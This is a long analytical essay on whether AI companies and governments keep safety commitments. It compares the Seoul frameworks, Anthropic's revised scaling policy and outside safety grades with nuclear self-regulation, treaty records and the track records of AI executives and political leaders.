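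The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. This gap doesn't show that the Forum made its members more careful, because the companies that joined may already have been the most committed, or large companies may publish more documents.

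A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, so it doesn't prove that the company broke it. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to explain how. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security, and the average was 17%. The scoring was generous on other points. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

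All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. None showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology. Companies seem to have kept the promises that suited them best, although some of the other promises were also harder to verify from public documents.

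Wang and colleagues can't tell how many of the companies would have done the same things without promising anything. The White House had not set up monitoring of the commitments or asked the companies to report on them. Much of the wording was also too vague to determine what would count as a breach. For example, the companies promised to "advance privacy", which nearly any company would say it does.

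### What happened after Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises, and four others joined later. Each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

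Anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework. Twelve of the 20 signatories had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. All three Chinese signatories missed the deadline, but so did American and European ones. Zhipu, since renamed Z.ai, still had no framework in July 2026, well over a year after the deadline.

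It is hard to hold companies to the frameworks that did appear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged all twelve against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers consider natural in such a young field. They were more troubled that vague wording often made it impossible to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. It is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that they hire outsiders to check. By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to do this.

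A 60% rate is poor for a promise this easy to keep. A framework can be a short document that a handful of employees write in a few weeks, and the company chooses its own thresholds. By contrast, keeping the promise not to deploy a dangerous model could cost a company billions.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy made conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stricter safeguards before going further. If it couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause.

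Anthropic's promise was never as firm as many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

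On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy and gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no single company could provide some of the safeguards, such as the highest level of security for model weights.

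The new policy adds that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew its promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage.

In terms of the three questions, Anthropic may well have meant the original promise. It spent heavily on safeguards against biological weapons, which it introduced in May 2025 and still promises to maintain. But it could not deliver the highest level of security alone, and it expected to have less reason to pause as its competitors caught up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic could change its promise whenever it liked,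 unlike Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not act on a change of mind.

The new policy retains some conditional promises. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has contained the risk of catastrophe or comes to believe that it has lost its lead. "Highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk, it will delay until it does at least as well. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match that safeguard but won't necessarily delay.

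Promises of this kind are easier to believe because a company gives up less by keeping them. A company with a large lead can stop without being overtaken, and a company whose rivals are all careful loses little by doing the same. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and one careless competitor releases it from the promise to match the others. Neither promise to delay would apply in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger.

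Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to weaken its promise to pause, but they came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have either paused and fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to pretend that its models added little to the danger. They thought it better to be honest about the limits, and they had never considered a pause likely. They also warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

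In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which also covers internal models that pose significant extra risks. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company reached one of these goals almost three months early. The goal was for its automated system to find ways around its models' safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. This work is useful, but Anthropic judged the result itself, and it calls these goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

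Being honest about the old promise's limits is a good reason to drop it, but dropping it still shows how little it was worth. Anthropic's board can approve a new version that takes effect the day the company publishes it. Nobody outside the company had to agree to the change or get advance warning.

### How outsiders grade the companies

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts could give each indicator as much weight as they liked, so the results are informed opinions rather than measurements. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and some of the experts are outspoken critics of the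 industry.

The table adds the results from Washington and Seoul. The numbers in brackets are averages on a scale where a C is worth 2 and an A is worth 4.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Seoul framework (METR) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C (2.28) |
| Google | 77% | Published | C (2.01) |
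| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not published | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Did not sign | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | F (0.33) |

The four companies that signed both sets of promises got the best grades. They are also rich American companies under close scrutiny, so signing may have had little effect on their grades. OpenAI could get both 83% and a C because Wang and colleagues assessed whether a company had done what it promised, while the experts assessed whether it had done enough. The Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control.

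OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower grades than in the previous edition in December 2025, and only Meta improved. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and that some now made them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

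The retreat began well before 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened its escape clause to cover cases where competitors were careless, and in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The promise both companies made in Seoul, quoted above, has no such exception.

This is strong evidence for the premise that both camps share. Four rival companies with different owners and different attitudes to risk came to the same conclusion about promising to stop alone. They may all have wanted an excuse, but if all four find the same excuse useful, that is still a reason not to rely on the promise.

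Checking on the companies may also be getting harder. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score in an index of how much AI developers disclose about their main models fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New criteria and newly added companies may explain part of the fall.

### Nuclear power and chemicals

Older industries have had decades to keep or break their promises. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect plants. Every American company that operated a nuclear power plant joined.

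INPO sends a team of experienced engineers, many of them from other companies' plants, to each site about every two years. They spend around two weeks watching people work, and then INPO grades the plant. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting. A bad grade is embarrassing and can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, backs INPO up with its power to shut a plant down.

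Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how this worked. For years INPO privately warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about its management, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a harshly critical report on its management, and early in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired. Peer pressure failed until a public agency acted, but that pressure then helped remove executives whom the agency had no power to dismiss.

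American reactors became much more reliable. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and companies learned from experience. Both organisations also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

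In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In response, the main American chemical trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and openness with their neighbours. In the programme's early years, members reported on their own progress, nobody from outside checked, and the association did not punish those that did nothing.

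King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared American factories of similar size in the same line of business, using the toxic emissions they must report to the government, weighted by how poisonous each chemical is. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, compared 1,759 factories between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16% relative to similar factories outside the programme. A company could improve its reputation by joining, without paying to clean up. The industry association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s.

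Inspections and sanctions explain much of the difference, but the nuclear companies also had stronger reasons to care about one another's mistakes. Another meltdown anywhere in the country might have closed every reactor, whereas the public could hardly give up chemicals. Most nuclear companies were also local monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could teach one in Georgia to run its reactor better without losing any customers.

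Like nuclear operators, AI companies fear that an accident at one company would hurt the others. But they compete for the same customers, which gives each a reason to hide any safety technique that also makes its models more useful. An AI version of INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, would therefore need stronger penalties than INPO did. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has announced no enforcement powers, so it has so far been more like the early years of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, than like INPO.

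### Do treaties change what states do?

Governments break promises as well, and most treaties seem to have less effect than their supporters hope. Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, collected 224 studies that tried to measure treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, while those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties more effective.

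Trade and finance treaties may work better because partners can retaliate against a violation. If a country blocks its partner's cars, the partner may soon block that country's wheat, and the country's farmers will then lobby their government to back down. Treaty partners have no similar way to retaliate against a country that tortures prisoners, since doing so would mean torturing their own.

The finding is consistent with governments usually keeping their treaties, because a government that promises only what it already planned to do can comply fully without the treaty having any effect. A treaty that nearly every country has joined is also hard to study, because few non-members remain for comparison. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a signed treaty on AI would slow anyone down. It also favours the certification scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which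 would use loss of market access as its penalty.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that an environmental treaty can have such a penalty. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned gas had begun to rise again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell within a few years.

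### A treaty Moscow broke and one it kept

The Biological Weapons Convention had none of these advantages. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs as weapons. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies. At about the same time, it began to expand its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research on medicines and vaccines.

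In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and for years some Western scientists found this plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors to check. A suspicious government could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had breached the convention.

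The Soviet promise failed on two of the three questions. Moscow could easily have complied, since closing a laboratory takes no special skill. But it probably never meant to, and it had little reason to change its mind while nobody could prove a violation. Some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating, and the Americans could not disprove this because their laboratories were not open to inspection either.

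In December 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan agreed to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched. Throughout those years, the Soviet government continued its secret work on biological weapons, which broke a different promise.

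Part of the explanation is that Gorbachev wanted the missile treaty, because it also removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. But he knew that if he cheated, the Americans would notice and stop destroying their own missiles. Missiles are large and easy to count, while a laboratory that makes weapons from anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines against it. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty required. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun to develop a banned missile by the mid-2000s. One case can't prove that the end of inspections caused the breach, but the order of events suggests it may have.

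### Which promises people keep

The promises differ in many ways, but two features account for much of their success or failure.

| Promise | Could others see a breach? | What would a breach cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO's standards | Yes, through regular inspections | Higher premiums, disgrace, possible closure | Large improvement |
| Early Responsible Care | Not reliably | Almost nothing | Members improved more slowly than others |
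| Publishing a framework after Seoul | Yes, easily | Mild embarrassment | 12 of 20 complied |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Only partly | Criticism | Withdrawn before it applied |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hardly | Little, without proof | Massive Soviet breach |
| Missile treaty of 1987 | Yes, until 2001 | The other side's missiles | Kept at first, broken later |

Promises seem to hold best when others can see a breach and penalize it. Even a large penalty is useless if nobody can see the breach. Visibility alone isn't enough, because eight companies ignored a public deadline set at Seoul and suffered little for it. This pattern is plausible, but seven or eight cases can't establish a law, and people remember dramatic failures better than quiet compliance.

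A promise is also more likely to be kept when keeping it is a small burden compared with the penalty for breaking it, which is why companies exchange warnings about flaws so readily. It also helps if each party keeps its word only as long as the others do, provided that everyone can see what the others are doing. If they can't, each has to guess, and a wrong guess can end the agreement. Embedded evaluators and treaty inspectors would both provide evidence of what each party is doing.

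Neither companies nor governments have a general advantage on this record. INPO, a private body, has a better record than most of the treaties that Hoffman and colleagues examined. But some of its power came from a public agency, as FINRA's does, and no purely private scheme among these cases did well on anything expensive. Governments can create inspectors and penalties that companies can't, but they often choose not to, and a superpower can withstand penalties that would ruin a smaller country.

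By the same reasoning, the companies that signed the White House Accord will probably hire their auditors by 31 December or soon afterwards, because anyone can see whether they have and the cost is small. A voluntary limit on internal models would be much less reliable, because a company could exceed it in private when it had most to gain. The United States and China would probably keep an agreement to notify each other of large training runs, at least for runs that their satellites could detect anyway. A promise not to study certain algorithms would be easier to break in secret, like the promise that the Soviet Union broke in its laboratories.

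Notice periods could make some promises more credible. A country that wants to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice. AI companies could similarly sign contracts with outside bodies that delay any weakening of their safety policies until six months after they announce it. A company that intended to keep its policy would lose very little by signing, while one that was already planning to drop it would probably refuse.

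## The credibility of the leaders who argue for each position

Much of the public argument about AI governance focuses on particular people. Critics ask whether Sam Altman tells the truth, whether Dario Amodei warns about AI in order to sell it, and whether Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would keep a treaty. The answers matter a lot for some proposals but hardly at all for others, such as those that rely on contracts or notice periods, which work the same way whoever signs them.

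### When a leader's record matters

When a leader argues that no company can slow down alone because its rivals would overtake it, anyone can check the premises, so the argument's strength doesn't depend on the leader's honesty. A leader's record does matter when they testify about something outsiders can't see, such as how their company's unreleased models behave. It matters most when they ask for trust, for example by promising that their company will stop if its next model is dangerous.

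On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, an interviewer asked OpenAI's Sam Altman whether Anthropic's approach to AI was safe. Altman replied that he didn't know and that he thought Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. He then called for shared safety standards and more openness between competitors. His argument requires little trust in him, because Anthropic could easily contradict him if its staff knew what happens inside OpenAI.

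Two proposals from the same person can also require very different amounts of trust. Suppose Altman offers two plans for enforcing a limit on OpenAI's models. Under the first, OpenAI polices itself. Under the second, outside inspectors stop 80% of attempts to exceed the limit. If an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Altman would respect the limit voluntarily, she should expect it to hold 50% of the time under the first plan and 90% under the second. If a damaging article then lowers her confidence in him to 25%, the figures fall to 25% and 85%. The article gives her a strong reason to reject self-regulation but hardly affects the case for inspectors.

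A call for outside control can still be insincere. A leader who expects governments never to agree on a treaty can safely ask for one while his lobbyists fight the laws that might pass. His lobbying is therefore better evidence of what he wants than his speeches. But inspections aren't a bad idea just because he might secretly hope they never happen.

### What Altman has said and done

In May 2023 Altman told Congress that a new American agency should license the development of large AI models, Quartz reports. Days later he, Greg Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the essay that made the idea of an "IAEA for AI" famous. It proposed an international authority that could inspect the most advanced systems, require audits of them and restrict their use. It also suggested limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow each year.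 Companies could start by voluntarily following some of the rules the authority might later impose, and models below a high threshold would need no licence or audit.

OpenAI and its leaders lobbied in the opposite direction. Two days after the essay was published, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the draft AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. In June, *Time* magazine published documents from 2022 in which OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, because it wanted the federal government to set such rules. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. That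 August, Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes state AI laws it considers too strict.

The 2023 essay said the systems of the time didn't need licences, so OpenAI could oppose strict rules for GPT-3 without contradicting itself. The California bill and the Senate testimony are harder to reconcile with the essay, because both concerned the most powerful models. Altman seems to have wanted strict oversight of future systems while resisting most of the rules legislators proposed for the next generation.

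Altman returned to the international position on 8 June 2026, when *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. The essay also lists an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals. It argues that people will need AI's help to make AI safe, but an automated researcher would also speed up the development that the organisation might have to slow.

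On 21 September, OpenAI called for a global coalition led by the United States (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Two days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). In October, he called the White House Accord "much better than nothing" (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). In Abu Dhabi, he said that developers should not determine AI's future alone (Vedomosti, 2026, *Глава OpenAI*). When he proposed limits on superintelligence on 30 November, he admitted that this was "not a natural position for me" (Mint, *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

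Altman's recent conduct fits these words better than his lobbying did. OpenAI paused training twice, and it postponed its share sale this year, citing safety. Brockman told the same November conference that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. However, OpenAI often acted after something had gone wrong. Altman had backed outside evaluators in September, but OpenAI did not announce teams from METR and Apollo Research until 16 November, the day California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental systems. OpenAI disputes the allegation.

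### The doubts about Altman's honesty

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, after nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. A law firm that reviewed the episode for a new board concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal.

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on more than 100 interviews, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*. It described memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, which the reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some board members thought the documents proved Altman could not be trusted with the future of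 humanity. The *New Yorker* article also covered OpenAI's safety work and Altman's dealings in the Gulf, which the reporters discuss with the law professor Kate Klonick in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026).

Sutskever and Amodei later founded rival companies, so their claims warrant some caution. But they compiled the memos while working at OpenAI, and several former board members later testified in court about why they had fired Altman (SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*). The whole account is therefore harder to dismiss as a competitor's revenge.

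After somebody threw a petrol bomb at his house, Altman responded to the New Yorker article, calling it "incendiary" and himself a "flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation" (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*). He apologized for being conflict-averse and for handling the fight with the old board badly, but did not admit that he had misled anyone. In May he testified that he was an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune's *Sam Altman*), which is weak evidence because a dishonest businessman would have said the same.

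Anyone who believes *The New Yorker*'s account has good reason to discount OpenAI's descriptions of its own private work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic, draws roughly the right conclusion from that account in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*. He asks whether people would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. They probably wouldn't, but it is hard to name anyone else they would want to make that decision alone.

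### Amodei, his alliance and his shareholders

Amodei's position has changed more openly. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI by securing its chip supply, "scaling quickly" and keeping key technology from its adversaries. Two years later, he asked the leading companies to slow down.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay between these two, explains part of the change. Amodei wrote it after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown alarming skill at hacking. He still supported the coalition, but he also compared frontier models to aircraft and called for binding rules at home. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. The government could block a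 model that failed. He had previously asked only for transparency, because he thought nobody knew enough in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules.

New evidence is a good reason for Dario Amodei to change his mind, and parts of his plan, such as keeping advanced chips from China, have stayed the same. He has been less strict about his commitment to democracy when Anthropic needed money. In July 2025 *Wired* published a memo in which he told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, even though this would probably enrich dictators, and Qatar's state fund invested that September.

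Anthropic has a similar history on the pace of AI development. In March 2023 it wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals' models on most common tests. The company argues that it must be at the frontier to do useful safety research and to influence others, which may be true, but the same argument would justify almost any release.

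Other parts of the record count in his favour. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it supported a law requiring large developers to disclose their safety practices. Early in 2026 it refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have allowed both uses.

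Anthropic's share sale created a new conflict of interest for Amodei about ten weeks after he called for a slowdown. The company and some existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion, a record (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025 (Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026)). Investors who bought shares for that kind of growth would notice if a slowdown ended it.

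On the day of the sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He argued that a company with more money is better placed to do the right thing. Anthropic can certainly survive a long delay, but its shareholders might not accept one much longer than the six weeks announced later that month.

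### Musk and his suit against OpenAI

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered his AI company, xAI, less than two weeks before the letter appeared. In August 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI too. Supporting the bill was riskier than signing the letter, because it might have become binding law. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call to slow down, two months after xAI received one of the lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index.

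Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of breaking a promise and "stealing a charity" by adding a for-profit business. He asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm and to remove Altman and Brockman, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

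On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. The law gave Musk three years to sue, and the jury had heard that he knew about the conduct in question as early as 2021. OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict showed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk replied that the court had ruled only on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

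As Musk said, the jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise, so he was wrong to treat the theft as proven. The evidence also weakened his claim to be a disinterested defender of the charity. Early in 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit arm or by merging it into Tesla, his car company (International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)). The other founders refused. Later he exchanged texts with Mark Zuckerberg about possibly buying OpenAI together.

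The most useful lesson from the case for AI governance is that a founding mission protects the public only if someone has the right to enforce it and does so in time. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had more influence than Musk. They obtained conditions on safety and on the non-profit's control before letting OpenAI reorganise in October 2025.

### Hassabis and Zuckerberg

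Demis Hassabis has proposed outside control for years. In February 2025 he suggested a CERN-like project for AGI research, an IAEA-like body to watch for unsafe projects, and something like the UN above them. In July 2026 he proposed the industry-funded testing organisation that became the planned Standards Authority. Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development* reports that Altman, in an October talk, referred to a merger of the leading laboratories as "the Demis plan", but Jagran Josh is an education website, so the report deserves some caution.

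Hassabis has less power to keep a promise than the other company leaders, because Google owns his laboratory. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never named the members. DeepMind later spent years negotiating for more independence and failed to get it. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. That spring Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. A promise from Google's board would therefore be more reliable than one from Hassabis, even if he is completely honest.

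In July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that open-weight models are safer because many people can examine them, and that they stop a few companies from holding all the power. People can download the models and test the first claim without relying on his word. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released this way. People have to trust Meta about the safety of any models it doesn't release, just as they do with other companies' closed models.

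Zuckerberg has also resisted limits fairly consistently. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accepted, and in September 2026 he declined to support an industry-wide slowdown. His consistency makes him easier to predict but doesn't strengthen his argument for speed. His company profits from speed, just as Anthropic might profit from a slowdown that preserved its lead.

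### The leaders who would have to keep a treaty

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei both asked the UN for global cooperation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Any serious agreement would depend on the promises of political leaders, whose records deserve the same scrutiny as the two executives' records.

In 2018 Trump left the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. He has also taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement twice. His predecessors made both agreements, so his treatment of his own trade deal with Canada and Mexico is more revealing. The deal took effect in 2020, and in 2025 he imposed new tariffs on both countries, though he soon exempted goods that met its rules. He rejects global control of AI but doesn't oppose all international verification.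 In September 2025 he told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using AI.

China has often called for international governance of AI. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, and in 2025 his government proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. His record on an older digital agreement is less encouraging. In September 2015 he and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. Security firms reported fewer such attacks for a time, though the decline had begun before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal, which China denied. Outsiders find it hard to prove who ordered a hack, and an AI agreement that relied on promises about secret research would also be hard to verify.

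Emmanuel Macron now wants companies to accept security principles before they can sell in a market. But in November 2023, his government joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the most general AI models in the EU's AI Act. The three governments preferred codes of conduct, initially without penalties. France was home to Mistral, then a promising young developer, so Macron's government was protecting a national company much as the US government does.

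António Guterres has been more consistent. He spoke favourably of an IAEA for AI in June 2023 and has asked for stronger governance ever since, which is good reason to believe that he means what he says. But he has little power to make governments act, so there is little reason to expect them to meet his deadlines. In July 2023 he urged them to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and they are still discussing it.

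Judgements of leaders' character also matter less once those leaders leave office. Suppose the United States, China and France signed a ten-year agreement at the start of 2027. Macron would have to leave office within five months and Trump after two years. Guterres would already have left the United Nations. Only Xi, whose country abolished presidential term limits in 2018, could still be in office when the agreement ended, at the age of 83. Successors would be responsible for keeping the agreement for most of its term, so a treaty's inspections and penalties matter more than the sincerity of the people who sign it. A six-month pact between companies depends much more on their current leaders.

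### Whom the public trusts

Polls show that many people have limited trust in both governments and companies. Pew Research Center asked about both in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and compared trust in several governments in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Gallup surveyed Americans for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security.

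| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, published April 2025 | 5,410 American adults, August 2024 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% had little or none |
| Same poll | Same sample | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Pew, published October 2025 | More than 30,000 adults in 25 countries, early 2025 | Trust in different governments to regulate AI effectively | Median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China |
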